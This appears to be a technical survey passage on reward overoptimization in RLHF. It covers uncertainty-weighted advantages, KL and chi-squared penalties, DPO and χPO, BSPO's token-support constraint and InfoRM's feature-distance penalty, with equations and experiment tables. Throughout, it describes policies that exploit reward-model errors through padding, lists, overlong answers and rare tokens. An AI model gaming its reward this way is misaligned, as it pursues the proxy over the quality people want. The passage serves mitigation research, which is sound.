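A method published in June 2026 trains the reward model on numerical ratings to predict a range of quantiles instead of a single score, and uses the median as the reward. It then uses a held-out set of ratings to determine how wide an interval must be to contain the actual rating 90% of the time. This procedure, called conformal calibration, does not assume any particular distribution, but it requires new responses to come from the same source as the held-out ones.

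The interval's width wᵢ becomes an estimate of noise, and subtracting the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards leaves an estimate of the real differences between responses:

noiseᵢ = (wᵢ / 1.645)²

S = max(0, s² − average noise) + a small constant

new advantageᵢ = S / (S + noiseᵢ) · (rᵢ − μ) / √S

The first factor of the new advantage is near 1 when a response's interval is narrow and near 0 when it is very wide.

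Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1. S is then about 18, and the padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. The good answer's advantage stays negative, moving from −0.15 to −0.22, because its reward is still below the group's average, which includes the padded answer's 20 at full weight. The method reduces an unreliable reward's influence on its own response but not on the others. Ono and colleagues allow a fragile advantage to change sign, but the weights here are always positive and so cannot do this.

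Very high uncertainty about one response can also stop the model from learning from the whole group. If the padded answer's noise variance were 200, the average noise would exceed the variance of the rewards, so S would shrink to the small constant and all four advantages would be close to zero. The formula makes this more likely than it should be because it divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645. For a normal distribution, that width is 3.29 standard deviations, so the formula gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance.

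To test the uncertainty estimates, Pan and colleagues selected the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how well the reward model predicted their ratings. The table gives the share of the variance in ratings that each method explained, on three public datasets:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
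| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best earlier method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Calibrated quantiles | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The calibrated intervals identified reliable predictions better than an ensemble did, and slightly better than the strongest alternative. The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment, but the experiments tested only the prediction of ratings on existing responses and applied no optimization pressure. The paper leaves a broader evaluation of policy training to future work.

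Two features of the method make its behavior under optimization pressure hard to predict. First, the intervals describe the spread of ratings, so they can be wide where raters disagree, even if data are plentiful. Second, the 90% coverage applies to responses like those in the held-out set, but optimization produces responses increasingly unlike them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts of this kind may make the intervals unreliable.

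## Staying close to the reference model

Uncertainty estimates become less reliable as a policy moves away from familiar responses, so another option is to limit how far it moves. In place of a strict support constraint, developers usually use a KL penalty, which discourages departures from the reference model.

### A substitute for a support constraint

Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so developers usually have to apply a support constraint's threshold to single tokens. The KL penalty needs no threshold. It uses log-probabilities that the trained model and the reference model compute anyway, and it is larger for responses that the reference model rarely writes.

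The penalty is a poor substitute when the labelers compared responses from other models. Suppose the reference model answers a question with a list 30% of the time, but only 1 in 10,000 responses in the preference data is a list. The reward model then has almost no evidence about lists, yet a policy can raise their share to 83% with a KL divergence of only 0.60 nats from the reference model. Conversely, the penalty discourages responses that labelers have judged many times if the reference model rarely writes them. Before DPO, developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues note in their 2024 study of overoptimization. This reduces the mismatch, but the fine-tuned model can still write many responses that nobody has compared.

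### An effect like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL coefficients. A larger coefficient made the gold reward level off earlier, at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold reward was the same with and without the penalty. Mismatched data can't explain why the penalty did so little, because the preference pairs came from the policy itself.

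The KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in gold reward. The gap between the two therefore widened, and Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off in all their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's objective also discourages large changes from a recent version of the policy, which slows the policy's divergence from the reference model. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Coste and colleagues found a small KL penalty more useful when they combined it with ensembles.

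### How proxy error grows as the penalty weakens

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives exactly how much reward the ideal KL-regularized policy gains. For that policy, π\*, the exact solution gives log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = r̂(y)/β − log Z. Averaging this equation over the policy's responses gives KL(π\* ‖ π_ref), and averaging it over the reference model's responses gives −KL(π_ref ‖ π\*). Subtracting the second average from the first leaves

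E_π\*[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] = β · ( KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π\*) )

The sum in parentheses is the Jeffreys divergence. Earlier theory had only an upper bound, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

This equation describes the reward that training optimizes, which in practice is the proxy. The gain in gold reward r is a covariance over the reference model's responses:

gold gain = Cov( r, exp(r̂/β) / Z )

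The gold reward therefore rises only if the exponential gives most of its weight to good responses. An invented example has three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 29.99% | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.01% | 2 | −1 |

The exact KL-regularized policy then gives these averages:

| KL coefficient β | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
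|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 1.88 | −0.76 |

The paper concludes that the loss from using a proxy grows as the KL penalty weakens, because the exponential magnifies reward errors more as β shrinks. This is the usual risk, but the formula does not imply it in every case. If the proxy and the gold reward have the same top response, both policies concentrate on it as β approaches zero, and the loss disappears.

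The paper proves that when the policy optimizes the mean of an ensemble of K reward models, the expected shortfall in gold reward shrinks as 1/√K, so using four times as many models halves the shortfall. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reward models are trained independently and average out to the gold reward, so it rules out errors that the models share.

Developers can estimate the covariance formula from the reference model's samples, which lets them calculate the best possible reward at each KL divergence before training. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit for n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive hyperparameter search. A method that reaches the limit can still overoptimize, because closeness to the limit measures only how efficiently the method pursues the reward it was given.

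### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose this probability is 1/t³ under the reference model, and a policy raises it to 10/t by multiplying the probability of every response that scores above t by the same factor. These responses then contribute more than 10 points to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and only 0.0024 nats for t = 100,000. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy is no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

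With light-tailed rewards, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever better responses.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They tested the larger model on another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with very high rewards, but a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered only a small part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed higher scores.

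Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has large random errors only for responses with quality between −1 and 1. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores still come almost entirely from these mediocre responses, and quality stops improving as selection becomes stricter.

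### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has a KL coefficient, but its loss contains only the log ratios of the responses in the preference pairs, so it does not measure divergence on the policy's own responses. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two variants that use the same log ratios differently. IPO moves the difference between a pair's two log ratios toward a fixed margin, and SLiC stops increasing that difference once it is large enough.

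Each method was trained with seven values of β. At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than the other methods and overoptimized less, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate declined little or not at all. The smallest models, at 1 billion parameters, moved furthest from the reference model, and their win rates declined almost immediately. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward predicted the win rate, so developers could not have detected the decline from these statistics.

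Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the weakness that RPO's supervised term addresses, which is that the loss does not determine how much probability unjudged responses get. If two labels contradict each other, a policy can minimize the loss while giving nearly all its probability to an unjudged response. The researchers also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair in a toy environment. With all three losses, training made both sequences in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

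In the summarization experiments, win rates first improved as the probabilities of the preferred responses fell and got worse only later, so a fall in these probabilities is not always a bad sign.

### A divergence that reacts to rare responses

The chi-squared divergence charges much more than KL for making rare responses common:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

Suppose the reference model gives a bad response a probability of 0.0001, and the policy makes it more likely while keeping the other responses in proportion:

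| New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9,999 |

Raising a common response's probability from 30% to 83% also gives a KL divergence of 0.60 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is only 1.3. The KL divergence is the same for this change as for the rise from 0.0001 to 0.1, even though the second multiplies a rare response's probability by 1,000.

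Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use chi-squared divergence because it limits how much the reward error can grow when the policy changes. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the reward over the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

E_π[ |r̂ − r| ] ≤ ε · √( 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref) )

In the three-response example, the reward model is wrong only about the bad response, by 3 points, so ε is 0.03. A policy that gives that response 10% of the time has an average error of 0.3, and the bound is 0.301.

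A chi-squared penalty therefore acts as an uncertainty penalty without an ensemble. Suppose π̂ maximizes E[r̂] − (κ/2)·χ², where κ is the penalty's coefficient, and let C be 1 + χ² for a comparator policy π. The steps that led to the penalty guarantee now give

E_π[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ ε√C + κC/2 + ε²/(2κ)

The second term is the loss due to caution, and the last is the remaining overoptimization error. Setting κ = ε/√C makes the whole bound 2ε√C, which depends on the coverage of only the comparator.

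In the same example, the gold reward stays above 0.99 for every κ from 0.03 to 0.3, while no KL coefficient brings it above 0.93. The example favors the chi-squared penalty because the good response is common. The penalty would suppress a correctly rated response with a reference probability of 0.0001 as strongly as it suppresses the bad one.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar penalty from a weaker description of the reward model. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, on the reference model's outputs. If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there, the proxy equals

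r̂ = ρ·r + √(1 − ρ²)·e

where the error e also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with r. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of e by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²)·χ² ) ) / ρ

For ρ = 0.9, raising the common response's probability from 30% to 83% guarantees a true improvement if the proxy gains more than 0.5 standard deviations. For the rare response, whose probability rises from 0.01% to 10%, the proxy would have to gain more than 4.4 standard deviations.

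Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than the reference policy. Their bound can rule this out, but not a drop in true reward from an earlier peak to a level still above the reference policy's.

Their language model experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward. With no penalty, the median true reward over five runs fell from the reference model's 16.37 to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median rose above the reference model's, to 16.81 for KL (standard deviation 0.27 across runs) and 16.94 for chi-squared (standard deviation 0.07). The difference between these two medians is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs.

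The other experiments involved long sequences of actions, where small changes can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but drove glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the states the policy reached worked better than penalizing differences in its actions. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two penalties are the same.

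### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues build the chi-squared penalty into DPO by changing one function in its loss. Let z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) for each response. DPO compares the values of β log z for the two responses in a pair, and chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) compares those of β·φ(z), where

φ(z) = z + log z

The new loss is

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β·φ(z_w) − β·φ(z_l) ) ]

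with differences larger than twice the reward range clipped. The function φ comes from a penalty that adds half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence, both with coefficient β. The chi-squared part supplies the pessimism. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, which the DPO substitution requires, because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero.

The extra z matters most when a response becomes much more likely. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ideal KL-regularized policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β), while the χPO limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

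Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and a dataset of n pairs. Response a₀ has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 0.5. Responses a₁ and a₂ each have a probability of 1/(2n), and one has a reward of 1 while the other has 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. About 14% of large datasets contain neither a₁ nor a₂, so training on them may pick the wrong one. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the wrong response 96% of the time, while χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time and a₀ about 99%. A larger β would help DPO here, but they also construct a harder case in which no β gives it a comparable guarantee. The supervised term that Liu and colleagues add to DPO also fails in that case, because the policies there lack the convexity that its proof needs.

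The main theorem bounds the loss against any comparator policy. With the best β for that comparator and N preference pairs, the bound is proportional to

V · e^(2R) · √( C · log|Π| / N )

where C is again 1 + χ² for the comparator, |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from, and V limits the differences in implied reward. This is a single-policy guarantee that needs no convexity. The best β depends on C, which developers don't know, and without that knowledge the bound grows with C instead of √C. The exponential factor makes the bound very large for wide reward ranges, as in the guarantee of Liu and colleagues.

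The theorem also assumes that differences in implied reward stay within V for every pair of responses, including those nobody has judged. This excludes policies that move nearly all their probability outside the data, as DPO can. But the clipping in the loss applies only to pairs in the dataset, so training does not enforce the assumption. Huang and colleagues also prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for any algorithm when preferences don't follow a reward function, for example when labelers prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

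For the experiments, they trained a summarization model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

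With the standard settings (β = 0.05 and one pass), χPO and DPO were nearly tied. χPO did better with longer training or a smaller β, where DPO collapsed. χPO also declined by 8 points between two and four passes at β = 0.05, so it did not eliminate overoptimization. The same β constrains χPO more strongly than DPO, and χPO's policies stayed much closer to the reference model. The results show that χPO tolerates a poor choice of β better than DPO, but not that it performs better at its best than a well-tuned DPO.

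### A chi-squared version of best-of-n

Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n, so 1 + χ² never exceeds n. By the inequality above, the average reward error of best-of-n is at most ε√n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for any large n there are problems in which the loss is about ε√n. But a small n may not produce a good response at all. Even with the best n, the guaranteed loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε.

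In the example with three responses, best-of-16 returns the good response 99.5% of the time. With n = 8,192, the bad response appears among the samples 56% of the time, and best-of-n then always selects it.

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose draws samples from the chi-squared-regularized policy without any training:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, r̂ − t)/κ over these responses is 1.
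3. Give each response the weight w = max(0, r̂ − t)/κ.
4. Go through a set of samples, accept each with a probability proportional to w, and return the first one accepted.

The method never accepts responses that score below t, and the weights of the others grow only linearly with their reward. In the example, setting κ = 0.1 gives t = 0.67 and weights of 0 for the mediocre response, 3.3 for the good one and 13.3 for the bad one. The method therefore returns the bad response about 0.13% of the time, and drawing more samples does not raise this figure.

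The number of samples needed is roughly R/κ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Sampling from a KL-regularized policy in the same way can take exp(R/β) samples. For a fixed κ, the upper bound on the loss doesn't grow with N, and the best κ makes this bound proportional to ε√C. Quality that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall as N grows, but not below that level. Choosing the best κ requires knowing ε and C, so developers would have to tune κ instead.

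The researchers tested the method on math problems from GSM8K and MATH, and on math and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows the lift in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, in percent. Best-of-n used n = 8,192, and the chi-squared method used the best κ for each case:

| Task and method | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | ArmoRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
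| GSM8K, chi-squared | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, chi-squared | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, chi-squared | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

The chi-squared method did better in 8 of the 12 cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest gain came on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than the reference model. The comparison favors the chi-squared method, since the researchers tuned κ but fixed n at a deliberately large value. They suggest that tasks with only right and wrong answers are a weak test because, in theory, best-of-n with a well-chosen n should already be close to optimal on them.

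All these chi-squared guarantees depend on the reward error over the reference model's responses. The theory behind χPO assumes that both responses in each preference pair came from that model, so more data reduces this error. If the pairs came from other models, the chi-squared penalty, like KL, can stay small even when the policy favors responses that are rare in the preference data. For the policy that raises the share of lists from 30% to 83%, the chi-squared divergence is 1.3 from the reference model but about 6,900 from preference data in which only 1 in 10,000 responses is a list.

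## Limiting the policy to outputs the preference data supports

KL and chi-squared penalties measure the policy's distance from the reference model, which may generate quite different responses from those that labelers compared. A support constraint can instead test the policy's outputs against the preference data. For long text, the effect of this test depends heavily on how "supported" is defined.

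### Support by response, token or feature

Let μ be the distribution of the text in the preference data. A language model trained on that text can estimate μ(y | x), the probability of a response y to a prompt x. The most direct definition counts a response as supported if this probability is above a threshold, but the probability depends mostly on length. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a 20-token response has a probability of about one in a million, and a 200-token response about 10^−60. A threshold low enough to include ordinary long responses therefore also includes almost all short ones, including strange ones.

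Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes the effect of length but hides a single very unlikely token. If one of the 200 tokens has a probability of one in a million, the geometric mean of the token probabilities falls only from 0.50 to 0.47.

A token-level definition requires μ to give every token a probability above a threshold, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A single unsupported token excludes the whole response. However, a response can contain any number of unlikely tokens if each is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.0001, a response of 200 tokens passes if each has a probability of 0.001, although the whole response has a probability of 10^−600. The policy may also raise the probability of each such token from 0.001 to 1, which over 20 tokens makes the response 10^60 times as likely as in the data. A policy can therefore pass the test at every token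 and still lack the coverage that the single-policy guarantees require.

Support can also be defined using the reward model's internal features, the numbers it computes from a response before scoring it. A response is supported if its features resemble those of familiar responses. This definition allows new wording and accounts for properties of the whole text, but it also allows any bad response that the features do not distinguish from a good one.

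### A floor for unsupported tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, build the token-level definition into PPO. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), gets the reward and μ from one model. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it keeps the language model's output layer, which predicts the next token, and adds the scoring layer beside it. Training minimizes

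L(r̂) − α · E[ log μ(a | s) ]

where L(r̂) is the Bradley-Terry loss, a is a token in the preference data, s is the prompt with the tokens before a, and α is 0.01. Rejected responses belong to the support as much as preferred ones, because the reward model has learned from them too. At three model sizes, the combined model predicted preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model.

The method changes how PPO values tokens. In reinforcement learning, the value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after choosing token a in state s and then following the policy. The standard way to compute it is to apply the Bellman operator repeatedly, which updates each value from the values one token later. BSPO uses a modified operator:

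- If μ(a | s) > 0, the new Q(s, a) is r̂(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ], as usual.
- If μ(a | s) = 0, the new Q(s, a) is Q_min.

Here s′ is the text after adding token a, a′ is the next token, sampled from the policy, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The floor Q_min = r_min / (1 − γ) is the value of receiving the lowest possible reward at every step forever, so no token can have a lower value.

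Suppose that after a supported token, the policy can finish with either a supported token, for a reward of 4, or an unsupported one that the reward model scores at 10. If the policy chooses the unsupported token 10% of the time, the standard value of the first token, ignoring the discount, is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. Replacing the score of 10 with a floor of −15 lowers that value to 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 15 = 2.1. If the policy never chooses the unsupported token, the value is 4 with or without the floor.

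The values of supported tokens don't change for any policy that stays in support, because the expectation covers only tokens the policy chooses, so the floor never enters the calculation. By contrast, an uncertainty penalty usually lowers the reward of even familiar responses a little.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

When applied repeatedly, the modified operator converges to a single set of values. After each application, any two sets of estimates differ by at most γ times their previous largest difference on supported tokens, and agree on unsupported ones. Dai and colleagues then consider a procedure that computes these values, chooses the highest-valued token in every state, and repeats. Unsupported tokens have the floor value and supported tokens have at least that value, so, barring ties, the new policy uses only supported tokens. According to the theorem, each round improves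 the policy until it reaches the best policy within the support.

The proof assumes exact values in every state, an exact test of support, and a policy whose choice of token in one state doesn't constrain its choices in other states. Neural networks only approximate these conditions. The proof also assumes that the policy reaches every possible partial response, but a policy that always chooses the highest-valued token writes only one response per prompt. The argument for steady improvement applies only once the policy produces only supported responses. The first step can lower the learned reward, because the policy may have to give up an unsupported response that the learned reward overrates.

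More importantly, "best" means best according to the reward being optimized, which in practice is r̂. Suppose two supported responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, but the reward model scores them 1 and 2. The theorem then guarantees that the policy converges to the worse response.

### From the theorem to PPO

A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so Dai and colleagues treat a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is below 0.0001. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward expected from the text so far. BSPO changes the critic's training target to −15 after an unsupported token and leaves it unchanged after a supported one. The rest of PPO stays the same, and developers can still add a KL penalty.

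The theoretical floor would be far lower, at −1,000 for a minimum reward of −10 and γ = 0.99. But in RLHF only the last token of a response receives a reward, so no value can fall below the minimum reward of −10. Dai and colleagues tried floors of −10, −15, −20 and −25 and found similar training curves.

The constraint is softer in PPO than in the theorem because the floor affects the policy only through the critic. PPO usually computes a token's advantage by adding up the changes in the critic's value from that token onward, with weights 1, w, w² and so on. Suppose the critic's value is 5, the policy generates an unsupported token, and the reward model scores the finished response at 8. An ideal critic's value drops from 5 to −15 after the unsupported token and rises to 8 after the next, supported one. The unsupported token's advantage is then −20 + 23w. With w = 0, which matches the theory,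 this is −20. With the common setting w = 0.95, it is +1.85, so training would still reinforce the token, though less than with the +3 it would get without a floor.

A neural critic may recover less abruptly, which would make the penalty stronger. In the experiments, the number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low throughout BSPO training but rose sharply under the methods that overoptimized. Forbidding unsupported tokens during generation would enforce the constraint exactly, but the finished policy would then need the model of μ to generate any response.

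Dai and colleagues describe the additional computation BSPO requires as negligible. Ono and colleagues tested BSPO independently on two small models and found that training steps took 25% and 32% longer than with their baseline, a GRPO variant.

### Whether unsupported tokens mark reward errors

BSPO rests on the premise that reward models are accurate on supported responses and unreliable on the rest. To test this, Dai and colleagues used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to label 30,000 pairs and trained a smaller proxy on them. They then ran ordinary PPO and collected the policy's responses. They paired each response with the starting model's answer to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The table shows how often they agreed in three runs with different random seeds:

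| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The proxy was about as accurate on supported responses as on held-out preference data. In every run, it was less accurate on unsupported responses, by 9 to 18 percentage points. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Training time and response length may explain part of this gap. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and late responses are also the most heavily optimized against the proxy. Longer responses are more likely to contain an unsupported token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses contain at least one such token, compared with 39% of 500-token responses. Responses under ordinary PPO grew until they approached the maximum length, so an unsupported token may partly indicate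 a long response from late in training. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of equal length from the same training step would show how much of the gap remains without these differences.

The figures also show that the test is imprecise. The proxy still ranked about 60% of the unsupported pairs correctly, so BSPO discourages many responses that the proxy had ranked correctly. The proxy also misranked roughly a quarter of the supported pairs, so optimization can still exploit errors within the support.

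The threshold matters, but it does not need to be exact. Dai and colleagues tried five values. The gold reward kept rising with 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001, and improved more slowly with 0.001 and 0.0000001. They suggest that the highest threshold wrongly treats some ordinary tokens as unsupported and that the lowest misses some unsupported ones. The hundredfold range of workable values helps developers, who cannot see the gold reward while tuning. But all these runs used the same kind of data, and a dataset with more varied wording could need a lower threshold.

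### Bad responses that pass

An uncertainty penalty hardly affects a bad response that every ensemble member overrates by the same amount. The token test doesn't use the reward models' scores, so it can exclude such a response, but only if at least one token is unsupported. It will probably exclude a string of odd symbols that happens to score well but allow a fluent, confident answer that contains a false claim.

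Lists and long answers, which ensembles failed to prevent, are hard cases for the same reason. In the dialogue data of Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of responses were lists, so the token that opens a list has an average probability of about 0.08, which is 800 times the threshold. Once a list has begun, its later items are likely continuations. A policy could write a list every time without using an unsupported token, because the test restricts which tokens the policy may use but not how often. A KL or chi-squared penalty increases with such a change in frequency, which is one reason to combine it with a support constraint.

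The test can allow responses far longer than those in the preference data because it checks each decision to continue separately. Suppose responses in the data continue after any given sentence with a probability of 80%. Only about one response in 650 then reaches 30 sentences, but each decision to continue still passes the test, so the policy can go on indefinitely. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, BSPO's responses stayed well short of the maximum length, although nothing in the method controls length directly. Overlong responses may have contained enough unsupported tokens for training to discourage them, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

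Unusual combinations of ordinary tokens raise a similar problem. In "17 × 24 = 418", every digit is a plausible next token, even though the answer is wrong (it should be 408). Two paragraphs that contradict each other can each consist of common phrases. Token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so an ideal μ would give a contradiction a lower probability than a consistent continuation, but it would rarely put any single token below 0.0001. The estimate of μ also becomes less reliable as the text becomes less like the preference data. After an opening that never occurs in that data, the model estimating μ has to extrapolate token probabilities, just as the reward model has to extrapolate scores.

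Limiting the policy to supported outputs also does not remove biases the reward model learned from the labels, such as sycophancy. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model and does not correct one that failed to capture people's preferences.

### Good responses that fail

A test that excludes a response because of one rare token excludes many good responses. An accurate medical answer may need a drug name that rarely appears in the preference data, and a better solution to a programming problem may use a function that is also rare there. The reward model might score both correctly from the rest of the text.

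Even responses drawn from μ itself can contain unsupported tokens. Each position has tens of thousands of possible tokens, and most have a tiny probability, but these probabilities add up. If the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 0.5% at each position, 63% of responses with 200 tokens contain at least one. A higher threshold increases this share. BSPO's floor helps here because it lowers the value of an unsupported token without forbidding it, so one rare word need not rule out a response that scores well throughout training.

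The opposite problem arises with prompts that the preference data never covered. Suppose the data contain no questions about tax law. In theory, no response to such a question is supported, so every token has the same floor value and no answer ranks above another. In practice, the estimate of μ comes from a language model that was trained on a vast amount of other text before the preference data, so it gives ordinary legal prose a high probability. The test then mostly measures fluency, while the reward model scores answers on a subject for which it has no comparisons.

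Dai and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Until someone solves it, developers need a separate check that the prompts used in reinforcement learning resemble those in the preference data. Results outside the original setup have been mixed. BSPO beat a three-member ensemble in three of Ono and colleagues' six settings and lost to it in the other three.

### Constraints on the reward model's features

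The best-documented alternative measures support in feature space. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) first trains a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a short vector h and computes the reward from h alone. The training loss includes a penalty on the information h carries about the response, so h tends to keep only what helps predict people's preferences.

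The starting model then writes a set of responses, and the researchers compute the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ of their vectors. During reinforcement learning, each new response loses reward in proportion to its Mahalanobis distance from this set:

D(h) = √( (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m) )

This distance measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 among the starting model's responses. A deviation of 0.5 in the first feature alone gives a distance of 0.5, while the same deviation in the second alone gives a distance of 5.

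The formula closely resembles the last-layer uncertainty penalty, which also divides deviations by how much the data vary in each direction. Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning in this feature space. Here, penalizing uncertainty and limiting the policy to supported outputs differ mainly in which responses are used to compute the matrix.

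Since the reward depends only on h, a response with typical features cannot receive an unusually high reward. Keeping h within its usual region therefore blocks a kind of overoptimization that the token test misses, in which a policy drifts toward extremely long answers made of ordinary tokens. If length affects h, these answers move away from the usual region, and if it does not, length has no effect on the reward either. On two sets of prompts, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model, and the distance penalty shortened them further. However, a bad response still passes if its features match those of a good one.

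To check whether a response's distance from the starting model's responses reveals overoptimization, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 flag responses that were overcautious, off-target, verbose or repetitive. Across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the flagged responses were much further away than the others. This result depended on both the features and the distance measure. In a standard reward model's features, outliers did not reliably correspond to flagged responses. In InfoRM's features, neither straight-line distance nor the angle between vectors clearly separated the flagged responses from the others.

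They also compared the penalty with a KL penalty and with no penalty, using InfoRM as the reward model each time. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the Llama 2 policy trained with the distance penalty, and how often it preferred the alternative. The remaining cases were ties:

| Test prompts | Wins against no penalty | Losses | Wins against KL penalty | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2% | 24.2% | 57.0% | 13.0% |
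| AlpacaFarm | 28.6% | 27.6% | 40.6% | 18.6% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2% | 16.3% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3% | 18.1% | 31.5% | 27.3% |

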